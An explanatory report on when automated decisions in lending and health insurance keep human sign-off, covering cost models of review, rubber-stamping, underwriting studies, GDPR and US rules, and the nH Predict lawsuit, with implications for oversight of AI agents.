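# Which automated decisions still need human sign-off, and what that predicts for AI agents

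## What human sign-off is, and when it pays

Human sign-off means that a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. Organizations that automate decisions keep sign-off for some and drop it for others. A lender's software may approve a loan without anyone reading the application, but in several US states a health insurer's software is not allowed to refuse a treatment on its own. Much of the difference comes from whom a wrong decision hurts and whether a person reviewing the file would catch the mistake.

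The same choice now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as run code, send messages or make payments. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a working day, and somebody has to decide which of them need a person's approval first. Lenders, insurers and hospitals faced comparable choices earlier, and their experience shows which decisions kept a human approver.

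A decision is *fully automated* when it takes effect without a person examining the individual case. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the spam filter as an everyday example, and contrasts it with a bank employee who decides on a loan after reading an AI system's credit assessment. A *favourable* decision gives the affected person what they asked for, while an *adverse* decision refuses it or takes something away.

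### Four arrangements

Suppose a burst pipe ruins a kitchen floor and the owner claims $2,000. The insurer's software misreads the date on the plumber's invoice, dates the damage to before the policy began, and refuses the claim. What happens next depends on where in the process the insurer's employees review decisions.

With sign-off, the refusal waits in a queue until a claims handler opens the file. A handler who checks the invoice sees the right date, and the owner never learns of the error. Sign-off takes up the handler's time and delays every claimant by perhaps a day or two, including the large majority whose claims the software got right.

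With *review on request*, the refusal goes out within minutes and a person looks at it only if the owner objects. This owner has good reason to object, but another might assume that the insurer knows its own policy, or think the sum too small to dispute, and then nobody at the insurer would see the file. Review on request also misses errors in the claimant's favour, because few people complain about an overpayment.

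A *sample audit* comes later still. The refusal takes effect at once, and some weeks afterwards staff check a share of the decided claims, say one in fifty. The owner's claim has a 2% chance of being sampled. If it is, the insurer can pay late. If it is not, the audit may still expose the fault in the date reader through somebody else's claim. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the weaknesses of sampling in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). People are harmed before the fault is discovered, and those outside the sample may get no redress, which matters most when the software does badly on one group.

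If nobody reviews the refusal, it stands unless the owner takes it to a court or an ombudsman. Insurers can mix these arrangements, for instance by auditing a sample of small payments while a handler signs off every large refusal.

### Required, chosen and nominal sign-off

*Mandated sign-off* is sign-off that a law, a regulator or a licence requires. All other sign-off is voluntary, so the organization can drop it once it isn't worth the money. Better software may therefore end voluntary sign-off fairly quickly, while mandated sign-off lasts until somebody changes the rule.

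Both kinds can become *nominal*, meaning that the person approves without examining the case. According to the EDPS, Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against welfare claims. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but many, working under targets that rewarded volume, processed them without proper review.

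Nominal sign-off is hard to recognize from the outside. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate alone is weak evidence of nominal sign-off, since careful officers would also agree very often with a system that was usually right. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a more useful test, which is whether the approver can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and overrule the recommendation in practice. The Polish advisers would have failed at least the last part of this test.

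### The cost rule

Whether sign-off is worth having depends on a few quantities that an organization can at least estimate. Let p be the machine's error rate and L the loss from one error. With no review, the expected loss per case is p × L. Now add a reviewer with a *catch rate* d, the share of wrong machine decisions that the reviewer stops. The errors that slip past cost p × (1 − d) × L, and the review itself costs c, which covers both the reviewer's time and the delay. Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. At a rate f they stop decisions that were correct, and each such stop loses a value B. Setting the two totals against each other gives the condition under which sign-off pays:

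p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs.

W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician of quality control, proposed a simpler rule for factories in 1986, as Michel Baudin's blog (2017) recounts. Under his rule, a buyer inspects every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a bad one, and otherwise inspects none. This is the formula above with a perfect inspector (d = 1, f = 0). Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves a version for software that reads invoices and bank statements, where the reviewer can make mistakes. Review is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of error by more than c/L. With f = 0, this is the same condition as p × d × L > c.

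In the insurer example, with invented numbers, the software gets 2% of claims wrong, each review costs $5, and reviewers never stop a correct decision.

| Loss from an error | Catch rate | Share of the loss that the insurer bears | Loss prevented per case | Sign-off at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.5 | all | $4 | drop it |
| $2,000 | 0.5 | all | $20 | keep it |
| $2,000 | 0.1 | all | $4 | drop it |
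| $2,000 | 0.5 | one fifth | $4 | drop it |

The second and third rows describe the same software and the same claims, but the reviewer catches half of the errors in the second row and only a tenth in the third. That difference alone makes sign-off cost more than it saves.

In the last row, a good reviewer still prevents $20 of loss for $5. But claimants bear four fifths of that loss, so the insurer saves only $4 and drops a worthwhile check. This is one reason lawmakers require sign-off, and it applies most to adverse decisions. The insurer loses money when software wrongly pays a claim, but the claimant loses it when software wrongly refuses one, at least until the claimant complains.

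A mandate guarantees that a person approves the case, but not how many errors that person catches. Suppose the insurer can comply with a hurried review that costs $1 and catches a tenth of errors. Because the insurer bears only a fifth of the loss, careful review saves it $4 per case and costs $5, while hurried review saves it $0.80 and costs $1. It loses less with hurried review, so it will prefer that. Counting everybody's losses, careful review is worth a net $15 per case and hurried review $3. So a rule that requires only a human approver leaves the organization with a reason to make the approval nominal.

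Assuming that f is zero also makes sign-off look better than it is. If reviewers stop one correct decision in a hundred, and each of those stops loses $1,600, the cost per case rises by about $15.70, to $20.70. That is more than the $20 loss that review prevents, even in the favourable second row.

Voluntary sign-off stops paying for itself once the software's error rate falls below break-even, which is 0.5% with L at $2,000 and d at 0.5. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends keeping review until the number of error-free audits reaches roughly 3 divided by the acceptable error rate, which is 600 audited claims here. In the paper's own test, 140 error-free drafts showed only that the error rate was below 2.1%, at 95% confidence. Lonkar calculates that a limit of 0.1% takes about 2,995 error-free cases, and more if the cases resemble one another,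 as invoices from a single supplier do.

The formula also treats each case as separate, which suits insurance claims better than it suits AI agents. An agent's mistake in one step can spoil the steps built on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this compounding effect to the same comparison of harm and review cost. Without the effect, the best policy is to review every action if the expected harm exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. When errors compound, it may be best to review some actions even if the average action's expected harm is less than the cost of reviewing it. In one illustration, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

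### Confidence thresholds

The 2% error rate in the example is an average, and some claims are harder to decide correctly than others. Much decision software estimates how likely each of its answers is to be right, so an organization can apply the cost rule case by case. In the second row of the table, review pays for any claim whose chance of error exceeds c ÷ (d × L), or 0.5%. The insurer should set a *confidence threshold* of 99.5%, letting the software decide alone when its answer is at least that likely to be right and sending the rest to a handler.

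For the $400 claims the same arithmetic gives a threshold of 97.5%, so a single cut-off for every claim would be wrong for one group or the other, a conclusion Lonkar draws in general terms. The right threshold can also depend on which answer the software gave. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of when to pass an automatic classification to a reviewer, treats a false alarm and a miss as unequally harmful. By the same reasoning, an insurer could require more certainty before automatically refusing a claim than before automatically paying one.

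Many systems therefore use two thresholds. Software accepts cases above the upper threshold and rejects cases below the lower one, and people decide the rest. If staff can handle only a fixed number of cases and both kinds of error matter equally, they should review the cases closest to even odds, according to *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026).

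The amount of work left for people varies widely, even between similar systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at flagging its doubtful answers. The amount also depends on the tolerated error rate. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tested a framework for fraud screening on three sets of transactions. Under its main settings, software could decide 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases alone. With an error limit of 0.1% for automatic approvals, the first share fell to zero and the third to 3.4%, while the second stayed at 67.4%. Audits add to the human work too. In the third set, people had to examine 43.1% of cases when checks on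 automated decisions were included.

Using a threshold assumes that people do better than the machine when it is unsure. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this with 1,501 online participants, who each judged 30 statements true or false after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. When the estimate was 50%, so that following the AI was no better than guessing, participants were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI. Review in those ranges lowers accuracy, even if it is free, because people overturn more right answers than wrong ones. In the formula, p is then so small that the term with f outweighs everything else.

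A second round of the experiment confirmed that the mixed policy is more accurate (74.9%) than leaving every statement to people who can see the AI's estimate (72.3%). Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how a newer model would change the best policy. With GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used in the experiment, the best policy left 45.5% of statements to people. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, it left 13.9%, and involving people raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over full automation. The participants were members of the public, and every error in the experiment counted the same, so the thresholds will not carry over to claims handlers or doctors, though the direction of change probably will.

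### Formal and real authority

The cost rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but in practice it changes. The classic explanation comes from organizational economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior has formal authority and a subordinate proposes projects. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, because she would probably choose something worse on her own. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior keeps formal authority.

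Rubber-stamping is then a sensible response to not knowing, and the model shows when people will choose not to know. The superior checks up to the point where

(1 − α × e) × B = marginal cost of checking

Here B is her gain from the best project (not the B of the cost rule), e is the probability that the subordinate is well informed, and α is the share of that gain she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. As the subordinate becomes better informed and more trustworthy, the left side shrinks and she checks less. Overload raises the right side, because each further check is a greater burden on a busy person, and urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole also find that when several owners share the return from a project, each usually monitors less, much like the insurer that bears a fifth of the loss.

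A claims handler reviewing a queue of software decisions is in much the same position as the superior. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) add an AI to the model and find that people put in less effort as the AI improves, even when they have the final say. Under some conditions, an organization does better with a less reliable AI because its staff put in more effort.

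Measured behaviour fits this fairly well. Participants in the fact-checking experiment spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds. *Counting the Bandages* isolates the effect of trust, though its reviewers appear to have been AI models, so the result applies to people only by analogy. Reviewers told that the drafts had a 3% error rate, when the true rate was 30%, looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Those told the true rate looked something up every time. Wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of the first group's briefs and in none of the second's.

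In the cost rule, p and d therefore tend to fall together. Suppose the insurer's software improves from a 2% error rate to 1%, and the handlers, who now see half as many mistakes, relax and catch a quarter of them instead of half. At $2,000 per error, the value of review falls by three quarters, from $20 to $5 per case, although the error rate has only halved.

Organizations can push back. The EDPS describes X-ray screening systems that insert fictional threat items at unpredictable moments and tell the operator at once whether they caught them. This keeps attention up, and it also yields a catch rate, which ordinary approval records cannot. (Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the figure can be too high.)

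The alternative is to check the decision after it is made. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation: the subordinate goes ahead without approval, and the superior evaluates the result later and reverses it only if letting it stand would do more harm than reversing it. Sample audits and review on request both work this way. They suit a *reversible action*, one whose effects somebody can undo fully and easily. If an insurer pays for a kitchen floor a month late, with interest, the owner ends up roughly where they should have been. But a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a treatment may be harmed by a month's delay in ways that later approval can't undo.

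## Consumer loans decided without an underwriter

Lenders let software refuse loans as well as approve them. For most consumer loans, no law requires an underwriter (the employee who judges whether to lend and on what terms) to sign off on either decision. Lenders that still employ underwriters therefore mostly do so by choice, and the loans they give them show when they think human judgement is worth its cost.

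### How an application reaches a person

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how lenders decide on car loans in the United States, where dealers arrange about 90% of these loans. The dealer sends the buyer's application to one or more lenders. Each lender gets a credit report, and its software combines the credit score with facts about the deal, such as the size of the loan relative to the car's value, the monthly payment relative to the buyer's income, and the car's age and mileage. The software approves applicants with a clean record, stable finances and a favourable deal. It refuses those with a bad record, heavy debts or a low score, and sends the rest to a credit analyst.

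Applications go to an analyst for two reasons. Some have terms outside the limits for automatic approval. Others contain incomplete or contradictory data, such as a Social Security number that doesn't match the address. The second group may include safe borrowers, but somebody has to call the dealer to sort out the discrepancy.

The analyst cannot see everything that went into the software's recommendation, and makes a fresh decision based on the lender's guidelines and their own judgement. That makes it harder for sign-off to become a formality, because the analyst has no finished decision to simply approve. Analysts can also use information that the software ignores. For example, a bankruptcy stays on a credit report for seven to ten years, but an analyst may see that the applicant recovered long ago. An analyst can also ask for proof when an applicant states an income that is implausibly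 high for their job, or approve a loan on conditions, such as a larger down payment or a cheaper car.

Nobody examines the automatic refusals, and a lender has trouble finding out how many are wrong. If the software wrongly approves an applicant, the lender learns of the mistake when the borrower defaults, but an applicant who is wrongly refused never gets the chance to repay, so no record of the error exists.

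Competition among lenders limits the harm that a mistaken refusal does to the applicant. Car dealers can send an application to several lenders, so a buyer wrongly refused by one may still get a loan from another, unless the mistake is in a credit report that all the lenders use. A patient whose health insurer refuses a treatment can't usually ask another insurer to pay, and several US states require human sign-off on such refusals.

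### Machines and underwriters on the same applications

Ordinary lending records make it hard to compare software with human underwriters, because lenders give them different applicants. One of the ten largest car lenders in the US avoided this problem with an experiment. After launching an automated underwriting system in 2013, it ran the system alongside its human underwriters and randomly assigned each application to one or the other with equal probability. The experiment covered about 2 million applications from more than 4,000 dealerships, and roughly 140,000 became loans.

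Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) report in *Rise of the Machines* that the software outperformed the underwriters. The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2% improvement. The software's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a 6.8% reduction. The final version, published in *Management Science* in 2025, gives the same 10.2% and 6.8% figures.

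Part of the extra profit came from the software charging about 0.44 percentage points more interest. But higher interest makes loans harder to repay, so it alone would not explain why fewer of the software's loans defaulted.

The software's advantage was largest on difficult loans. Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by how far off a prediction of default was likely to be, and the profit gap widened as complexity rose. It also widened with ordinary signs of risk:

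| Borrowers | Software's profit advantage |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter by credit score | 4.1 points |
| Highest quarter by credit score | 1.9 points |
| Lowest quarter by debt relative to income | 1.3 points |
| Highest quarter by debt relative to income | 3.6 points |

According to the published version, underwriters and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results worsened considerably, while the software's stayed fairly steady.

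At this lender, people did worst relative to the automated system on the loans whose outcomes were hardest to predict. That is a problem for confidence thresholds, which leave the hard cases to people. A possible explanation, according to Jansen and colleagues, is that people have a limited capacity to analyse complex problems.

Their other explanation is about incentives. If a high-risk borrower's loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, or $25,000 for a $20,000 car, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate. Lenders compete for each dealer's business, so an underwriter who wanted to win a deal with a risky borrower had a reason to structure the loan just below the limit, where a competitive price was still allowed.

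The loans just under 125% fit this account. The borrowers underwriters accepted there had weaker credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies than expected from the underwriters' other borrowers, and the underwriters undercut the software's interest rate by more than they did elsewhere. After 36 months, the default rate just below the line was 8 percentage points (38%) lower on the software's loans than on the underwriters'. The profit gap there was about 7.5 points, compared with 2.7 points overall.

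So part of the lender's gain from automation came from removing a conflict of interest. The cost rule in the previous section accounts for reviewers who miss errors through inattention or lack of skill, but a reviewer may also have a reason to let a bad decision through. In that case, changing what the lender rewards may help more than giving its staff more time per file.

Each application in the experiment went either to an underwriter or to the software, so the results do not show how many of the software's errors an underwriter would have caught. They also do not show whether either one refused people who would have repaid. They do show that fully replacing underwriters with the software made the lender more money, at least among this lender's customers and in normal economic times.

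### Why some lenders keep underwriters

Many lenders have kept their underwriters, which is surprising if software is both cheaper and better. Khoei uses records that issuers of publicly traded car-loan securities must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which show whether software or a person underwrote each loan.

| Who underwrites | Lenders |
|---|---|
| Almost entirely software | Capital One, CarMax, Exeter Finance, Ford Credit, Hyundai Capital, Mercedes-Benz Financial, World Omni |
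| Software and people | Ally, American Honda Finance, BMW Financial Services, GM Financial, Nissan Finance, Santander, Toyota Financial Services, Volkswagen Financial Services |
| People only | Fifth Third Bank |

Similar lenders differ a lot. Nissan's finance company underwrites more than half of its loans by hand, while GM's relies far more on software, although both mainly finance new cars sold under their parent company's brands. The shares also barely moved between 2018 and 2022, so lenders were not simply at different stages of the same transition. (The records cover only loans that lenders made, and so reveal nothing about who decided the refusals.)

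Khoei mentions several possible reasons, including that underwriters can consider what a dealer tells them and can handle deals that bundle a loan with insurance or servicing. Her main hypothesis is that underwriters are most valuable when the economy changes suddenly and past data become a poor guide. She used the COVID-19 pandemic to test this.

Khoei's method relies on credit-score cutoffs in how two lenders assign applications. At Nissan, the chance that software decides a loan jumps by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen, it jumps by 20 points at 660 and by 24 points at 700. A borrower who scores 721 is almost the same risk as one who scores 719, but is more likely to get an automated decision at Nissan. Khoei compared how 179,968 loans on either side of these cutoffs, and close to them, performed before and after the pandemic began.

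She found no significant difference in defaults between automated and human underwriting before the pandemic. Afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months, 9.1 points within 24 months and 14.3 points within 36 months.

The direction of this result deserves more confidence than its size, which is hard to take at face value. Only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months. The estimate applies only to borrowers whose underwriting method changes at the cutoff, about one in eighteen of those near it after the pandemic began. For the 14.3-point figure to hold, more than 14% of that small group would have had to default when software approved them, and far fewer when a person did. That is arithmetically possible, because it would raise the overall default rate just above the cutoff by only about 0.8 points.

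A second comparison by Khoei, between lenders that rely entirely on software and lenders that also use human underwriters, gives more believable estimates. After the pandemic began, default rates at the fully automated lenders rose by 1.2 percentage points more within 12 months and 2.6 points more within 36 months. The effect is still large, since 4.7% of loans in this wider sample defaulted within 36 months. But the two groups of lenders also differ in other ways, and the pandemic may have hit their customers differently.

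The terms of the loans suggest what went wrong. Underwriters began to make smaller loans than the software did, over shorter periods and for a lower share of the car's value. Khoei thinks they realized that government support had temporarily inflated credit scores and anticipated layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit hardest. The software had no data on how people repaid loans in a pandemic. Khoei's explanation is plausible, but the records contain only the terms of each loan, not the underwriter's reasons.

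The gap narrowed when Khoei extended the analysis to three years after the shock, presumably because lenders had retrained their models on newer data. People were therefore most useful while the models were out of date and lenders didn't yet have the data to retrain them.

Lenders with underwriters cut the automated share of their loans by only 2.6 percentage points during that period, because existing staff had little spare time and new underwriters take a long time to train. Fully automated lenders had nobody to send the loans to. A lender that wants human judgement in a crisis has to pay for it beforehand, like insurance. Suppose a team of underwriters costs a lender $1 million more than it saves in a normal year, and a severe shock comes once in ten years. The team is worth keeping if it saves more than $9 million in the year of the shock, but a lender that looked only at recent error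 rates would disband it.

The two studies are compatible, partly because they look at different borrowers. Those in the Jansen experiment were very risky. The 1.6-point reduction in the default rate was a 6.8% drop, which implies that almost a quarter of the underwriters' loans defaulted. The borrowers near Khoei's cutoffs were fairly safe, and in both studies people and software did about equally well with safe borrowers in normal times.

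Software's advantage in judging risky borrowers seems to depend on the state of the economy. Its advantage was largest with these borrowers in the experiment, but they were also the group on which fully automated lenders did worst in the pandemic. The rise in 12-month defaults was 2.6 points larger among borrowers with below-median credit scores than among the rest. One possible reason is that a risky borrower's repayment depends heavily on circumstances such as keeping a job. Software can learn from past loans how those circumstances usually turn out, but its predictions are badly wrong when they change.

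### Personal loans and home loans at one lender

Lenders differ for many reasons, so it helps to compare products within a single company. Upstart (2026), an American firm whose AI models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported that 91% of the loans made through its platform in the second quarter of 2026 were fully automated. Upstart (2026) reported the same share for the first quarter, and the share a year earlier was 92%.

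This number is defined narrowly and counts only loans that were made. Of the people who asked Upstart for a rate in the second quarter, 19.7% ended up with a loan. The figure leaves out the rest, whether Upstart's software refused them, they disliked the offer, or they gave up when someone asked them for a payslip. It also counts only work that Upstart requires, which excludes a car dealer's work, for instance. For car and home loans, it covers the process only up to approval because, the company says, some local rules and outside parties require human action before the money is paid out.

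The 91% also reflects mostly small, unsecured loans. The average loan was about $7,600, and each loan counts once, so a small personal loan has the same weight as a large line of credit secured on a house.

Home loans are much less automated. In Upstart's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Paul Gu said "more than one quarter" of the company's home loans were fully automated in the first quarter of 2026. These are home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against the value of their house. On a call about the following quarter, management acknowledged that automation was lower for loans secured on a car or a house, and said it had a lot of room to rise.

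Upstart's account of its progress suggests that the gap for home loans is due at least partly to extra paperwork rather than higher risk. On the same call, the company reported that it had streamlined borrower verification and closing for home loans, and that making such a loan cost 15% less than in the first quarter. Changes like these reduce the work involved without making borrowers less likely to default.

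Income checks are part of that work. In April 2026 Upstart added more detailed bank account data to its income checks for home loans. It said the change made the checks more accurate and the loans easier to sell to investors. So loan buyers also influence how much proof a lender collects.

Risk still matters indirectly. Lenders have more to check on a home loan because a mistake about who owns the house, or who else has a claim on it, could leave a large loan without the security that justified its low interest rate. A $7,600 personal loan has no property to check, and the lender has less to lose if the stated income is wrong. But these questions have definite answers in a land register or a bank statement, and answering them doesn't take the kind of judgement that Khoei's underwriters seem to have exercised in 2020. Sign-off that exists only because records are hard to reach is likely to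 disappear once software can reach them. Upstart's published figures don't show how many of the remaining home loans need sign-off only for that reason.

### Mortgages and business loans

The organizations that buy or insure ordinary American mortgages largely determine when a person must be involved. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, each provide software that checks applications against their guidelines. According to Khoei, both systems return either "Accept," which means the company will buy the loan, or "Caution," which means an underwriter must review the loan to determine whether it is eligible.

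The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that insures mortgages, has a similar scorecard called TOTAL. It rates each application "Accept" or "Refer", and a human underwriter gathers more documents for referred applications and makes the decision. FHA policy also bars lenders from denying an FHA-insured mortgage solely because of TOTAL's assessment.

This is a form of mandated sign-off that applies only to bad results. A good scorecard result is enough for the borrower's credit to pass, but a bad one triggers a human review instead of a refusal. Car lenders, which no such agency supervises, let their software refuse people without human review.

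Less is public about large business loans, but banks generally keep people in charge of them. Usually, a loan officer can approve loans up to a set amount, a senior officer can approve larger ones, and a committee decides on the largest. Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, banks should define the powers and limits of each decision-maker, including any automated model.

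The cost rule would predict this, because a few days of an analyst's time cost very little compared with a possible loss of several million dollars. Large companies also differ from one another more than car buyers do, and a bank has fewer similar past loans that software could learn from.

Jansen and colleagues cite some direct evidence that people add value in business lending. In a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), human discretion improved somewhat on a machine's recommendations. The people in that experiment worked with a model's output, whereas the car-loan experiment compared people against a model, so the two results do not conflict. Small-business lending also offers a parallel to Khoei's findings. She cites Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) on online lenders that relied on data-driven models. In March 2020 these lenders sharply cut back or stopped lending, apparently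 because they could no longer trust their models.

### What a refused applicant can demand

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants who are refused a loan to the specific main reasons. The lender must generally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and a refusal must either state the reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. "Debts too high relative to income" would be specific enough, but saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score would not.

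Reasons help applicants spot some errors, such as a debt that isn't theirs. But the regulation does not require a person to make the decision, choose the reasons or reconsider the case. A lender can comply by having software produce the letter, if the reasons are accurate.

In the EU, by contrast, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the bloc's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Read alone, Article 22 seems to require human sign-off.

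The exceptions allow a fully automated decision if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract, if national or EU law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. An EU lender that meets one of these conditions can therefore refuse applicants automatically, as long as it offers review on request.

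Companies might get around Article 22 by splitting the process, so that one company's software calculates a score and another's employee formally makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau. A bank had refused an applicant a loan because of a SCHUFA score, and the applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

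The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection, because otherwise Article 22 would not have covered the bureau, which had not refused the loan, and the bank couldn't explain a score it had not calculated.

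Under the judgment, a bank employee who almost always follows the score does not keep the process outside Article 22 simply by signing off. The test is how much the outcome depends on the machine, which is more demanding than asking whether a person approved it. The court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive avoids much of that difficulty. It has applied since 20 November 2026, through national laws that member states had to pass. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can request human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. The consumer can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, give the lender their own view, and request a review of both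 the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application after automated processing must also tell the applicant about the right to a human assessment.

The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages, which have separate EU rules. It requires only review on request, not sign-off. The duty to inform applicants helps those who may not realize they can object. It is less help to someone who needs a car this week and may go to a different lender instead of waiting for a review. The right is only weeks old, so it is too early to know how many people will use it or how often lenders will change their decisions.

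The United Kingdom, by contrast, has loosened its rules. It kept the GDPR's text after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, a lender no longer needs to qualify for one of the three exceptions and can usually rely on its own legitimate interests as a legal basis.

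The safeguards after the decision remain much the same. A British lender must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a lender can't avoid these duties by having an employee approve refusals without reading them. It also has little reason to try, because it may now automate refusals and review only those that applicants object to.

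## Health insurers and the refusal of treatment

Unlike a lender refusing a loan, a health insurer in many US states needs a clinician's sign-off before it refuses a treatment as medically unnecessary. It may let software approve the treatment without staff review. Three lawsuits help explain why lawmakers require a clinician, and one of them shows that the rule achieves little when the clinician signs without reviewing the request.

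### What an insurer decides

In *prior authorization*, an insurer decides before a treatment whether the plan covers it. In *claims review*, it usually decides afterwards whether to pay and how much. Insurers also review care in progress, such as a long stay in a nursing facility. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a guide from the health policy research organization KFF, describes these as related steps with similar decisions and appeal rights.

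At each step the insurer may ask whether the treatment is *medically necessary*, meaning roughly that a patient in this condition needs it by accepted clinical standards. Answering that can take clinical judgement, while other questions are administrative, such as whether the plan excludes cosmetic surgery. Most laws that require a clinician apply only to decisions about medical necessity.

Many more health insurers are using or exploring AI to approve treatment than to refuse it. State insurance regulators surveyed 93 companies and published the results in 2025. Among those selling individual major medical insurance, 68% were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests and 12% to refuse them, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

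### One request from start to finish

Suppose an 80-year-old woman breaks her hip. After surgery, her hospital wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. She has a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run version of the public insurance for older Americans. Her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, leaves requests to cover such stays to naviHealth, another company in the UnitedHealth group. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, describes what happens next.

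A care coordinator, usually a nurse or a therapist, reads the request and can approve it but not refuse it. If the coordinator can't tell whether the stay is medically necessary, the case goes to a medical director, a licensed physician who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides whether to approve or refuse the request. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, or roughly 16 coordinators for each director.

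Once the patient is in the facility, a program called nH Predict compares her with similar past patients. It estimates how long she will stay, how much function she will regain and what help she will need at home. The coordinator uses the estimate to help choose the next review date, though the coordinator's clinical judgement is supposed to decide it. On that date, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either extends the coverage or refers the case to a medical director. If the medical director finds that she no longer needs daily skilled care, the plan stops paying, and she can appeal.

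An Iowa law in force since July 2026 explicitly lets insurers use an algorithm for the initial review of a prior authorization request, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Insurers may not use the algorithm as the sole basis for refusing, delaying or downgrading a request on grounds of medical necessity.

Federal rules require a similar arrangement in Medicare Advantage. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers may use algorithms in coverage decisions, but they must judge medical necessity by each patient's circumstances. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review a refusal. KFF notes that in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, a managed care plan's refusal must come from "an individual" with appropriate expertise, although those rules don't mention AI.

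### The nH Predict lawsuit

In November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth Group, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care in nursing facilities. The company replies that only medical directors refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case now depends on whether the company kept that promise.

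In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluates and pays the staff involved. The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the allegation, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the software may not explain the whole increase.

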